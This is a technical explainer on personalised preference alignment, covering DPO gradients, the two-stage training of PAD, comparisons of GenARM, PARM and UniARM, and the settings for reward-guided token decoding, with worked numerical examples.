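Doubling the weight lowers the loss because the model already ranks the pair correctly, and the larger weight raises the probability it assigns to the chosen answer. For a user who chose the other answer, the two sums would be swapped, and a weight of −1 would give the lower loss of 0.598.

Before training, the backbone and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693, for any weight. The preference head therefore gets no training signal until the backbone has changed, which is one reason to train the backbone first.

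P-DPO, the personalised loss that Kirk and colleagues used in PRISM-X, puts a learned vector for each user in front of the prompt. The log-ratio itself therefore depends on the user, and there is no $w$ outside it. P-DPO also mixes in the same loss for a generic user, whose vector is then used for users who were not in the training data.

### What the gradient does to each response

The gradient shows how the loss responds to a small change in each response's log-probability:

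$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\log\hat\pi_\theta(y^+)}=-\beta w\,\sigma(-m),\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\log\hat\pi_\theta(y^-)}=+\beta w\,\sigma(-m)$$

When the weight is positive, a training step pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with equal force. In the example with a weight of 1, the force is 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045. It would shrink to about 0.002 if the margin reached 4, and grow to about 0.098 if the model ranked the pair wrongly by a margin of 4. Most of the learning therefore comes from pairs that the model ranks wrongly or ranks correctly by only a small margin.

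*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that the gradient is larger for the rejected response whenever the chosen one is more probable. This is true of the gradient with respect to the probabilities, because the same absolute change moves the logarithm of a small probability further, but the two formulas show that it is false for the gradient with respect to the log-probabilities.

The two probabilities can move in the same direction even though the forces on them are equal and opposite. Both forces change the same network weights, and two answers to one question often share much of their wording, so pushing one down can pull the other down too. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes this result, called likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response's probability falls even as it rises relative to the rejected response's. According to *Displacement-Resistant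 Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), DPO tends to drive both probabilities toward zero.

The loss does not prevent this. If the sums fall from 3.0 and 1.0 to −1.0 and −5.0, the margin at a weight of 1 rises to 0.4 and the loss falls to 0.513, even though the chosen response is now less likely than under the reference model. The lost probability must go to other text. In a steering system, tokens that appear in neither response could then get positive log-ratios, which would give them a bonus that no comparison supports. Considering only the base model's most likely tokens limits the damage, but some of those tokens may have gained probability in this way.

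### What the comparisons leave undetermined

As in any Bradley-Terry model, the absolute level of the rewards is arbitrary, so sums of 103 and 101 fit a pair as well as 3 and 1. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) shows that the constant added to the rewards can differ between prompts, as long as it is the same for both responses in each pair. A reward of 3 for an answer to one question therefore can't be compared with a reward of 2 for an answer to another.

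The loss also doesn't determine how a response's reward is divided among its tokens, which affects steering. If the chosen response's total of 3.0 consists of 2.5 for "photovoltaic" and 0.5 spread over the other words, the model will steer strongly toward "photovoltaic". The model will hardly steer at all if each of 150 tokens contributes 0.02.

Credit assignment means working out which tokens deserve credit for the preference. A training step pushes equally on the log-probability of every token in the chosen response, including "the". Credit can still become more specific over many pairs. Common words appear about equally often in chosen and rejected responses, so the pushes on them roughly cancel, while "photovoltaic" appears mostly in answers that suit experts. This takes a lot of varied data. If the expert answers in the training set also tend to use bulleted lists, the list markers will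 get credit too.

The evidence on how well this works is mixed. Rafailov and colleagues got an encouraging result with their altered job-offer summary, but changing a few words in an otherwise identical summary is an easier test than the pair of responses shown in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025). On that pair, DPO gave nearly uniform rewards to all the tokens. It gave lower rewards to several wrong tokens but missed subtler differences.

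Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, tracked token rewards through training and found that the tokens with the largest rewards early on were often different from those at the end. Rewards are least settled early in training, which they suggest explains an earlier finding that punctuation and line breaks can get too much credit. They also found that a token's reward varied more between checkpoints where the reference model's next-token predictions were less certain, with a rank correlation of 0.86. This is a problem for steering, because a bonus is least reliable where several tokens are plausible, which is also where it is most likely to change the text.

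Their remedy gives each token its own weight in the loss, based on the size of its log-ratio and the reference model's uncertainty. In one setting with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, rose from 40.8% with DPO to 50.6%, but the score on another test, MT-Bench, fell from 8.2 to 6.9. Both scores are for text the tuned model wrote, so they don't show whether the new log-ratios would steer a different model better.

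Log-ratios also depend closely on exact wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models from each of six language models, using the same data and loss. One computed the reward from the log-ratio and the other from a separate output layer. The log-ratio version was usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, though it did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. They explain that raising the log-ratio of one response can leave unchanged, or even lower, that of a response with the same meaning but different tokens. A reward model that has learned to favour "photovoltaic" for experts may therefore have learned little about "PV modules". PAD uses the log-ratio despite this weakness because it gives a score for every token.

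### Length

The sums of 3.0 and 1.0 could also come from a 150-token answer and a 50-token answer that both average 0.02 per token. The longer answer then wins only because it has more tokens. PAD uses the plain sum, whereas *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, uses the average per token, which would make the margin in this example zero. However, averaging undermines the theoretical argument for treating log-ratios as token rewards. That argument relies on the value of the prompt cancelling between the two responses, and it no longer cancels when the sums for responses of different lengths are divided by those lengths.

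Averaging also can't remove a preference for length from the labels. The PRISM researchers told their models to keep answers under 50 words, partly to stop length from influencing the ratings. Even so, the models that Kirk and colleagues tuned on those ratings for PRISM-X gave opening answers 71 characters longer than those of models without this tuning. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 57% higher odds that a participant would choose the answer.

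Ferrara and colleagues trained models on choices by 227 real annotators and found that DPO lengthened answers by 96 tokens in a small model and 68 in a larger one. They also prove that comparisons can't show whether this is a fault. If every annotator favours long answers equally, the choices look the same whether length makes an answer better or all the annotators are biased, so we can recover only the differences between annotators. Their method adds a bias term for an attribute the developer names, and it removed about half of the extra length.

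Penalising length directly can cause other problems. In the same experiments, an existing penalty removed 77% to 89% of the extra length but left the model biased towards shorter answers. At its published strength, it cut answers to 138 tokens and led to more Markdown formatting than ordinary DPO. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that in 11 of 12 earlier experiments with length penalties, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in reward across the model's own answers.

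A personalised system can't remove the effect of length entirely, because some users care about length, and "verbosity" is one of the HelpSteer2 labels. A sensible approach is to match the lengths of the two responses when the label is "expert" and let them differ when it is "concise".

### Wrong labels

People also contradict themselves. In PRISM-X, the average rank correlation between a participant's ratings and their ranking of the same four conversations was 0.57. Without ties, the ratings and ranking would agree on about four in five pairs of conversations.

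Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the damage from wrong labels by reversing some of 19,852 comparisons at random. They compared each resulting model with one trained by DPO on the original labels, so a 50% win rate would mean no harm. DPO's win rate fell to 45.9% with 10% of the labels reversed and to 34.5% with 30% reversed. Real inconsistency is probably less harmful than random reversals at the same rate. People contradict themselves mostly on close calls, which the Bradley-Terry model already allows for, whereas random reversals also affect pairs where one answer is clearly better.

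It is hard to tell whether a single label is wrong. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knew the true margin $d$, and thought a reversal as likely as not, would misjudge whether a label was reversed at least $1/(1+e^{|d|})$ of the time. That is 45% for a margin of 0.2 and 12% for a margin of 2. Their method gives less weight to labels that conflict strongly with the model's predictions, and it kept the win rate between 53% and 55% at every rate of reversal. However, at most half of the comparisons it flagged were reversed.

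This method would be risky for personal data. A model trained mostly on other people's choices will often contradict someone with unusual tastes, and the correction would then discount that person's preferences as mistakes. Asking people to judge a few pairs twice is a safer check, though it uses some of the few comparisons each person is willing to make.

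## Training in two stages: shared features first, preference weights second

PAD goes through its comparisons twice, with the same loss each time. On the first pass, training changes the backbone and holds every preference weight at 1. On the second, it changes only the preference head. Chen and colleagues set out the procedure as Algorithm 1:

1. Make two copies of the backbone. Freeze one as the reference model and attach the preference head to the other.
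2. In stage one, keep the head frozen, set every entry of the preference vector $w$ to 1, and tune the backbone on all the comparisons.
3. In stage two, freeze the backbone. For each comparison, let the head compute $w$ from the description of the preference, and adjust the head to lower the loss.
4. Keep the tuned backbone and the head.

The margin in the loss is the KL coefficient times the weight times the gap between the two responses' summed log-ratios. Stage one changes only the gap, and stage two then changes only the weight. Suppose the coefficient is 0.1, the weight is 1 during stage one, and a pair labelled "helpful" starts with a gap of 2, which gives a margin of 0.2. Training might widen the gap to 20, which raises the margin to 2. In stage two the gap stays at 20, and the head can raise the margin to 3 by increasing the weight to 1.5. If stage one left a pair with another label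 ranked wrongly, with a gap of −5, the head could correct the ranking with a negative weight.

The stage-one weights are almost certainly meant to all equal 1, as they do in the paper's algorithm. The main text calls them a "unit vector", which normally means a vector of length 1, so each of the 4,096 equal entries would be 1/64. If the weights scale the numbers in the network's last layer, every logit would shrink to 1/64 of its size, and odds of 600 to 1 between two tokens would become 1.1 to 1.

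### LoRA and the training settings

Chen and colleagues tuned the backbone, Llama 3 8B, with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and learns a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{m\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times n}$$

The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the correction can have. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, but at PAD's rank of 8 the correction is built from only 65,536 numbers. PAD applies LoRA to all layers. If that means every linear layer in the network's 32 blocks, the adapter has about 21 million numbers, or 0.26% of the model. $B$ normally starts at zero, so the tuned backbone begins as an exact copy of the reference model. Switching the adapter off restores the reference model, so a program can store the 8 billion shared weights once, though it still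 has to run the network twice.

Training used four H100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Each GPU processed 4 comparisons at a time and accumulated gradients over 8 rounds, so each update drew on 128 comparisons. The learning rate, which sets the size of an update, was $5\times10^{-6}$ and fell along a cosine curve. Training lasted three epochs, or passes through the data, which is about 5,300 updates if each of the 225,000 items gives one comparison.

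That learning rate is low for LoRA. Lin and colleagues trained PARM at a rate a hundred times higher, though for only about 500 updates. Anyone who rebuilds PAD and finds the log-ratios close to zero after stage one should probably try a higher rate first. They will also have to choose the KL coefficient and the head's starting values, and decide whether each stage gets three epochs, because Chen and colleagues don't specify these. The starting values matter because a linear layer usually begins with small random numbers, so $w$ would jump from all ones to arbitrary values when stage two starts. Setting the head's weights to zero and its constant terms to 1 avoids the jump.

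### What freezing the backbone buys

Every preference uses the same features, on the same scale. Holding the weights at 1 in stage one fixes that scale. If the backbone and the head were trained together, doubling all the log-ratios and halving all the weights would leave every margin, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

Freezing also makes stage two easy. The log-ratios no longer change, so a program can compute them once for each response and store them. Taken literally, PAD's formula has a separate log-ratio for each feature, which makes stage two logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. Its loss has no suboptimal local minima where training could get stuck.

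If the backbone supplies only one log-ratio per token, stage two learns just one weight to multiply it by for each description, and the best weight depends on how reliable the backbone is. Suppose every pair has a margin of either 0.5 or −0.5 when the weight is 1. If the backbone ranks 80% of the "helpful" pairs correctly, the best weight for "helpful" is 2.8. For a preference that it ranks correctly 60% of the time, the best weight is 0.8, and at 50% it is zero. The head would then scale the log-ratio according to the backbone's accuracy on each preference, which is useful but far from a profile of someone's tastes.

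The saving in trainable parameters is small, because a linear layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, nearly as many as the LoRA adapter. The personal part is small only in that each preference is represented by 4,096 numbers. The labels in PAD's training data also contain only about a dozen distinct descriptions. Training a linear layer on a dozen inputs fits its outputs for those inputs and mixtures of them, but its output for anything else depends partly on its starting values. Because all the descriptions share one head, training it further on a new preference can change the preference weights it produces for the old ones, unless the developer has stored them.

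### What freezing costs

Stage two can only reweight what stage one learned. Where the tuned backbone still makes the same predictions as the reference model, the log-ratio is zero whatever the weights are. For instance, none of PAD's labels concerns rhyme. Unless stage one happened to change how the backbone treats rhyming words, no preference vector will make the system favour rhyme, and a developer who wants that has to retrain the backbone.

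Opposed preferences can cancel out in stage one, when every weight is 1. If the backbone isn't given the labels, equal numbers of "expert" and "plain words" records produce a gap of zero, which stays zero whatever weight stage two gives it. If 70% of the records favoured the expert answer, the gap would be positive, and a negative weight could reverse it for users who prefer plain words. In general, though, stage one would keep what people agree on and lose much of the disagreement that personalisation needs.

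Training both parts together can avoid this. If the head starts with a weight of 1 for "expert" and −1 for "plain words", both kinds of record push the backbone's log-ratios in the same direction, so the feature that separates the two groups grows.

### Whether the backbone really ignores the preference

PAD largely avoids the cancellation because its template puts the preference in the backbone's prompt, so the backbone can learn to respond to it even with every weight fixed at 1. The backbone is then no longer preference-agnostic, though the derivation assumes it is. Stage one becomes ordinary DPO on prompts that state a preference, and could produce a working personalised reward model without stage two.

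This would change the explanation of how PAD handles new preferences. Llama 3 already learned well what "creative" means in its original training. A backbone that has learned to follow stated principles may well follow one that wasn't in the comparisons, and this seems at least as likely to produce generalisation as a linear layer trained on a dozen descriptions.

The published material leaves it unclear whether the prompt includes the user's preference during generation. The decoding algorithm omits it, but the case studies show it written above the instruction. If the backbone received the description during training but not during generation, it would be scoring input of a kind it wasn't trained on.

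An ablation, which removes one part of a system to see how much the rest depends on it, would answer the question. Chen and colleagues varied the guidance strength, the number of candidate tokens, the way of choosing among them and the base model, but reported no test that separates the two stages. Four versions would be enough:

| Preference in the backbone's prompt | Preference weights | What the version is |
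|---|---|---|
| Yes | All 1 | Stage one alone |
| Yes | Learned | Both routes together |
| No | Learned | The method as derived |
| No | All 1 | One general reward for everybody |

The first version needs no extra training because it is the system at the end of stage one. If it performed as well as the second, the preference head would be adding little.

### Three other ways to divide shared and personal parts

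GenARM, PARM and UniARM also steer a frozen base model with token-level rewards. Their preference vectors are much shorter than PAD's and have named entries, such as 0.7 for helpful and 0.3 for harmless. The entries are non-negative and add up to 1. The user or developer sets them directly, so these systems don't need a preference head.

*GenARM* (2024) shares the least, with its one reward model per preference dimension:

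$$\text{score}(a)=\log\pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\log\pi_i(a\mid s)$$

GenARM uses the reward model's log-probabilities directly, without a reference model. This would be wrong for a DPO-tuned model, but GenARM's training loss also leaves out the reference model, so training fits the log-probabilities themselves to the comparisons. As a side effect, an untrained reward model already changes the text, whereas an untrained PAD backbone has no effect. If the untrained reward model is a copy of the base model and the strength is 1, the rule squares the base model's probabilities, and a 70/30 choice becomes 84/16.

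Adding a preference dimension requires one new reward model, and the existing ones don't change. Lin and colleagues object that independently trained models can conflict when combined. One likely cause is that their scores differ in scale. With equal weights, the model whose scores vary more from token to token will determine most of the choices.

PARM replaces the separate models with one model whose LoRA correction depends on the preference vector:

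$$W'=W+s\,\big(B_1W_1A_1+B_2\,W_2(w)\,A_2\big)$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. The first product is the same for every preference. In the second, a small linear layer computes the middle matrix $W_2$ from $w$. Lin and colleagues gave each product a rank of 4, so with two preference dimensions the layer turns 2 numbers into the 16 entries of $W_2$. They prove that when $A$ and $B$ are fixed and only the middle matrix $W$ varies, the corrections $BWA$ span a space of $r^2$ dimensions, compared with $r$ for ordinary LoRA. For any single preference, $BWA$ is still an ordinary LoRA correction of the same rank, because $BW$ is just another thin matrix. The extra dimensions let the model change more from one preference to another.

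PARM learns everything in one stage. At each step, the program draws a random preference vector, takes comparisons for every dimension, and weights each dimension's loss by its entry in the vector. If it draws 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, the helpfulness comparisons count for 70% of the loss. The printed loss has a sign error and, as Lin and colleagues define the labels, would lower the better response's score. The model sees many different vectors during training, so opposed preferences don't have to cancel. Asked how to commit insurance fraud, the steered model listed methods when all the weight was on helpfulness and refused when all of it was on harmlessness. However, the linear layer has one input per dimension, so adding a dimension means changing the layer and training again on comparisons for all of them.

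Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, come closer to PAD's original idea of shared features that each preference reweights. They start from a sentence for each objective, such as "The response should be cheerful and amusing." The reward model's own embedding layer turns each sentence into a vector, and the system averages these vectors using the preference weights. From the result, small matrices compute a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\eta$ for each of the shared features $h'$:

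$$\tilde h=(1+\gamma)\odot h'+\eta$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. If we read PAD in the way that best fits its dimensions, its weights scale features in the same way, but only in the last layer. UniARM scales features inside the attention layers and trains the shared features and the adjustments together. It also adds a second loss, which trains the model to pick the better response overall under the sampled weights.

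Describing objectives in words could let a developer add a new objective without adding parameters. But Xie, Ban and colleagues tested only descriptions of objectives they had trained on, so a developer should still expect to retrain. They also claim better parameter efficiency than PARM, but with three dimensions and PARM's ranks, their method saves 16 of 65,600 parameters on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

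| System | Shared across preferences | What a new preference dimension requires |
|---|---|---|
| PAD | Tuned backbone and preference head | Possibly nothing; more training of the head, or of the backbone if the feature is missing |
| GenARM | Only the original frozen weights | One more reward model |
| PARM | One LoRA product, plus $A_2$ and $B_2$ in the other | A wider linear layer and a full retraining |
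| UniARM | Shared features and the matrices that adjust them | A new description and probably a full retraining |

### How well the three designs work

These papers measure results over a range of preference vectors. For each vector, they score the steered text with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then plot the two average scores as a point. The hypervolume is the area that the points dominate, measured from a fixed reference point. With the reference point at zero, points at (3, 1) and (1, 3) dominate an area of 5, and adding (2, 2) raises it to 6. The mean inner product is calculated by multiplying each score by its preference weight, adding the products, and averaging the sums over the vectors. Higher is better for both measures, but a system that ignored the weights and always scored (3, 3) would get a mean inner product of 3, more than a responsive system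 that scored (3, 1) for weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

The table gives hypervolume and then mean inner product on the same task, in which 7-billion-parameter reward models steer Alpaca-7B on questions that invite harmful answers. The third row comes from *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different group from PAD's. The numbers are comparable only within a row.

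| Experiment | GenARM | PARM | UniARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 99.3 / 0.80 | 113.4 / 2.59 | – |
| Xie, Ban and colleagues | 97.7 / 1.78 | 109.0 / 2.75 | 129.2 / 3.58 |
| Chen, Zhu and colleagues | 110.7 / 0.506 | 102.6 / 0.502 | – |

PARM clearly beats GenARM in the first two rows and loses slightly in the third. It lost by more when Chen, Zhu and colleagues steered a 65-billion-parameter model, with a hypervolume of 222 against GenARM's 262. Their training and generation settings differed somewhat from the original ones, and a lead that depends on such details is weak evidence that one design is better. None of these experiments includes PAD as a baseline, so they can't show whether its frozen backbone does better or worse.

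The same group also developed CAGE+, which changes only how the system uses their trained PARM reward model. It queries the model once per objective, with all the weight on that objective, then models the objectives as parties that each choose how much reward to offer for a token. Hypervolume rose from 103 to 177 with no further training. Some of the gain may come from stronger steering, because CAGE+ multiplies the offered rewards by 10, while PARM's usual strength is 1. Either way, how a system combines rewards during generation seems to matter at least as much as how it divides the shared and personal parts in training.

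The evidence for UniARM's lead comes from one group's experiments. The comparisons favour UniARM in one respect, because Xie, Ban and colleagues labelled the training pairs with open-source reward models and graded the output with the same kind of models. They attribute PARM's weaker results to entanglement, in which its shared part picks up features that belong to one objective. As evidence, they show PARM's scores moving erratically as the weights change. On a question about vandalising a classroom, PARM's helpfulness score went from 3.8 to 11.1 to −3.6 as the helpfulness weight fell from 0.6 to 0.4. But UniARM isn't perfectly steady either. On their other example, its helpfulness score rose from −0.4 to 2.7 as the weight fell over the same range.

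The evidence for having a shared part at all is better, because two groups found the same effect. With a total rank of 8, Lin and colleagues got a hypervolume of 104.4 when the preference-dependent product used all of it and 113.4 when half went to the shared part. Xie, Ban and colleagues, with their second loss switched off, got 99.5 without the shared part and 123.5 with it. These results support PAD's assumption that preferences have features in common, but not freezing those features, because both systems train the shared and personal parts at the same time.

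### Training and running costs

For each token, GenARM runs the base model and one reward model per preference dimension, while PARM and UniARM run the base model and a single reward model. PAD runs three models, including the reference model, regardless of the number of preferences.

PARM is faster than GenARM, but by less than the factor of $k$ that Lin and colleagues describe for $k$ dimensions. In their own measurement, with three dimensions, 1.1-billion-parameter reward models and a 7-billion-parameter base model, generating 512 tokens took 39.0 seconds with PARM and 48.4 with GenARM, a factor of 1.24. The base model takes up most of the time in both cases, which limits the gain from removing two small reward models. The gain is greater with larger reward models. With 7-billion-parameter reward models and a 13-billion-parameter base model, Xie, Ban and colleagues measured 8.7 seconds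 for 128 tokens with either PARM or UniARM and 18.6 with GenARM. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, with two dimensions and 7-billion-parameter models throughout, measured 14.3 seconds per prompt for PARM and 22.3 for GenARM.

UniARM matches PARM's speed by folding the scale and shift into the reward model's weights before generation starts. This works well for one user at a time. A server handling many users at once would need a copy of the folded weights for each preference vector, or would have to apply the scale and shift as a separate step at every token.

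Training takes little compute in all three. In the rerun by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, each adapter took 1.6 hours to train on one 40 GB A100 GPU, and GenARM needed two adapters while PARM needed one. Retraining PARM for a new dimension is therefore a minor expense, and labelling comparisons for that dimension will usually cost more.

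## Generating text: the decoding loop and its settings

Once training has ended, PAD writes an answer one token at a time. Chen and colleagues set out the loop as Algorithm 2:

1. Take the user's instruction as the starting text.
2. Run the base model on the text so far to get a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
3. Keep the $k$ most probable tokens and discard the rest.
4. Compute the preference vector from the description of the preference, and use it to compute each remaining candidate's weighted log-ratio.
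5. Multiply the weighted log-ratio by the guidance strength and add the candidate's base log-probability.
6. Append the candidate with the highest total and go back to step 2, until the text ends or reaches the length limit.

Algorithm 2 recomputes the preference vector at every step, but a program can compute it once per answer because the description it depends on stays the same throughout. The published formula for step 6 has an expectation over the base model's tokens inside the maximum. Read literally, the formula would average the candidates before comparing them, so anyone rebuilding the system should leave the expectation out.

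Step 3 helps PAD mainly by removing tokens to which the base model gives low probability, since their log-ratios are the least reliable. It saves very little computation, because one run of the backbone and one of the reference model give log-ratios for the whole vocabulary. In *ARGS*, a larger $k$ takes more computation because the reward model scores each candidate separately.

### One step with numbers

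Suppose the base model is about to start an answer, $k$ is 3, and the candidates are "Sure", "Briefly" and "First". One user wants brevity and another wants detail. The numbers are invented, and the log-ratios already include each user's preference vector.

| Candidate | Base probability | Log-ratio for brevity | Log-ratio for detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.50 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Briefly | 0.30 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
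| First | 0.20 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

With a strength of 1, the score of "Briefly" for the first user is $\log 0.30+0.8=-0.40$. "Sure" gets −1.09 and "First" gets −1.61, so PAD writes "Briefly". Softmax turns the scores back into probabilities:

| Candidate | Brevity, strength 1 | Detail, strength 1 | Detail, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Briefly | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| First | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.63 |

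The user who wants detail still gets "Sure" at strength 1, even though the log-ratio for "First" is 0.8 higher. The base model makes "Sure" 2.5 times as likely as "First", and the log-ratios raise the relative probability of "First" by a factor of only $e^{0.8}$, about 2.2. "First" takes the lead once the strength passes $\log(2.5)/0.8$, about 1.15. Because PAD always takes the top candidate, a strength of 1.1 leaves this token unchanged and a strength of 1.2 switches it to "First". The same setting can therefore personalise the text for one user and leave another user's text exactly as the base model would have written it.

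### Strength and the number of candidates

Chen and colleagues used a strength of 1.0 and 10 candidates, which they chose to maximise the average reward on validation data. They allowed at most 128 new tokens, roughly a hundred English words, which is enough for a concise answer but would cut off many comprehensive ones.

The average reward is a questionable target because the reward models for different qualities use different scales. In one comparison, steering raised the helpfulness score by 0.28, the harmlessness score by 0.20 and the humour score by 1.74. If the validation average gave these scores equal weight, humour would have influenced the choice of settings much more than the other two qualities.

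In their sensitivity tests, the rewards rose with the strength up to a point, after which helpfulness and harmlessness fell. The researchers suggest that a very high strength takes the text too far from the base model's knowledge. Changing the number of candidates barely affected the rewards, though a larger number may have made the vocabulary slightly more varied.

$k$ should matter little when the system always takes the top-scoring candidate. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.5 and the tenth has 0.005, the tenth needs a log-ratio 4.6 higher to be chosen at strength 1. A higher strength reduces this gap, so $k$ and the strength are best tested together.

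Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, did this for a different system, called PARGS, which trains an ordinary reward model on unfinished text as well as complete responses. It draws each token at random according to the combined scores. The table gives the average reward for summaries of Reddit posts:

| Candidates | Strength 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
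|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 3.31 | 3.65 | 3.72 | 2.20 |
| 10 | −0.02 | 3.35 | 3.88 | 3.88 | 2.65 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 1.04 | 2.07 | 2.21 | 2.88 |

With 5 or 10 candidates, the reward peaks around a strength of 2 and then drops sharply. With 15, it is still rising at 2.5, although the paper's text describes a peak at 2.0 for every $k$. At a strength of 1, going from 10 candidates to 15 cuts the reward from 3.35 to 1.04, probably because sampling gives every extra candidate some chance of being drawn, and it takes a higher strength to make the poor ones rare. Switching PAD from taking the top token to sampling would therefore require tuning $k$ again. The strengths don't carry over either, because the two systems' rewards have different scales.

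A fixed $k$ also does not adjust to how certain the base model is. After "the United States of", almost all the probability is on "America", but a $k$ of 10 still keeps nine other tokens. Berdoz and colleagues filter with a threshold of 0.1 instead of a fixed number of candidates. In the usual form of such a filter, a token stays if its probability is at least a tenth of the most likely token's. That would keep all three candidates in the example above but only "America" here.

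### Taking the top token, sampling, or choosing among whole answers

Chen and colleagues compared three ways to use the scores. Greedy decoding, their standard setting, always takes the top candidate. Stochastic decoding samples from the top ten. In best-of-$k$, the base model writes ten complete responses without steering, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Stochastic decoding and best-of-$k$ used a temperature of 0.7. Temperature divides the scores before the softmax, so a value below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. In the brevity example, a temperature of 0.7 would raise the chance of "Briefly" from 56% to 64%.

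The table shows average rewards, with the spread across three runs in brackets. The paper calls the spread a standard deviation in one place and a variance in another.

| Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 1.06 (0.00) | 0.83 (0.00) | −0.92 (0.00) |
| Greedy | 1.34 (0.00) | 1.03 (0.00) | 0.82 (0.00) |
| Stochastic | 1.33 (0.07) | 0.93 (0.01) | 0.92 (0.12) |
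| Best-of-$k$ | 1.21 (0.06) | 1.09 (0.03) | −0.78 (0.34) |

Greedy decoding has zero spread in this column because it produces the same text every time it is run on a given prompt. It may still work better on some prompts than others, and a retrained reward model might give a different result.

Chen and colleagues conclude that sampling and best-of-$k$ align better than greedy steering on some qualities, but the evidence is thin. Sampling scores 0.10 higher than greedy steering on humour, which is less than the spread between sampling's runs, and 0.10 lower on harmlessness, where the spread is only 0.01. Best-of-$k$ scores 0.06 higher than greedy steering on harmlessness but took almost five times as long.

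The humour column shows the clearest difference between steering and selection. Steering raised the score from −0.92 to 0.82, while choosing among ten answers barely changed it. Selection can find only what the base model already writes fairly often. If one answer in fifty were funny, ten draws would include a funny one only 18% of the time, whereas steering can make funny words more likely throughout the answer. The score used to pick the winning answer may also have weakened best-of-$k$. Chen and colleagues don't specify whether they picked the answer with the highest reward or the highest combined score, and the combined score favours typical text.

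Sampling is the obvious choice for a user who asks the same question twice and wants two different answers. Otherwise, these results give little reason to switch from greedy decoding, which is also easier to debug because a bad answer can be reproduced.

### Missing candidates and excessive strength

A token outside the top $k$ can never appear, whatever its reward. If $k$ were 2 in the example, the loop would discard "First", and the user who wants detail would get "Sure" even at a strength of 100. The same rule applies to the end-of-text token, so an answer can't stop early for a user who wants brevity unless that token is already among the base model's ten most likely next tokens.

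When this failure occurs, raising the strength stops changing the text while the user's preference remains unmet. It can be confirmed by computing the combined score for the whole vocabulary and counting how often the highest-scoring token lies outside the top $k$. PAD's models allow this with almost no extra computation. If it happens often, a higher $k$ may help, but if the missing tokens are extremely improbable under the base model, changing the prompt or the base model is safer.

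Steering too strongly first affects qualities the user didn't ask to change, as when helpfulness and harmlessness fell in PAD's tests. In worse cases the text becomes incoherent. ARGS normally uses a reward weight of 1.5, but GenARM reports that this weight produced gibberish on the longer answers of AlpacaEval 2. GenARM had to lower the weight to 0.4 to avoid this, and found that the problem grew as responses got longer. PAD's tests have a 128-token limit, so they can't show whether PAD remains stable over several paragraphs.

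Searching harder for a high score can have the same effect as a high strength. Rafailov and colleagues tried beam search, which keeps several partial texts at each step instead of one, on summarisation models they had tuned with DPO. With five beams, the summaries' win rate against human-preferred summaries, as judged by GPT-4, rose by 10 to 15 percentage points. With more than five, the win rate fell and the summaries became far longer. The researchers took the growing length as a sign of over-optimisation, in which the search finds texts that score well because of the reward's mistakes.

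The diversity score that Chen and colleagues report is a poor way to detect incoherence. For two-, three- and four-word sequences, it divides the number of distinct sequences by the total number, then multiplies the three results. Repetitive text scores low, but random words would score close to the maximum because they rarely repeat a sequence. Diversity rose slightly with strength in PAD's tests, which could mean richer vocabulary or the beginnings of incoherence. Reading a sample of answers at each strength is a better check, and so is tracking their length and average log-probability under the base model.

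### Scoring text that is not finished

*ARGS* scores unfinished text with a reward model trained on complete responses. Rashid and colleagues prove that such a model can give unfinished text any score without fitting its training comparisons any worse. For instance, it could score all unfinished text as zero and assign the whole reward at the last token. It would then rank finished answers perfectly, but it would affect only the base model's choice of the last token.

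The theorem describes what the training loss permits, but a real network might still generalise sensibly to fragments. Rashid and colleagues checked this on 40 pairs of summaries. They left a quarter of the pairs whole and cut the others to 25%, 50% or 75% of their length, and two people picked the more promising summary in each pair. A reward model trained on full summaries agreed with them 80% of the time on whole summaries, but 50%, 43% and 50% on the fragments. The fragment results look like guessing, but each figure comes from at most ten pairs, and people also find it hard to judge a quarter of a summary.

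To fix this, they cut both responses in a training pair to the same length and assume that the beginning of the chosen response is better than the beginning of the rejected one. This is often false for a single pair, since both might open with "Sure". With unlimited data, however, the reward gap between two fragments reflects how likely the first is to lead to the preferred response. The resulting system, PARGS, raised the average reward on Reddit summaries from 1.57 with *ARGS* to 2.36. The gains were smaller on two sets of general prompts, from 0.01 to 0.21 on one and from −0.97 to −0.88 on the other, and the second gain could easily be due to chance. Part of the gain on summaries came from sampling, since a greedy version of PARGS scored 2.06.

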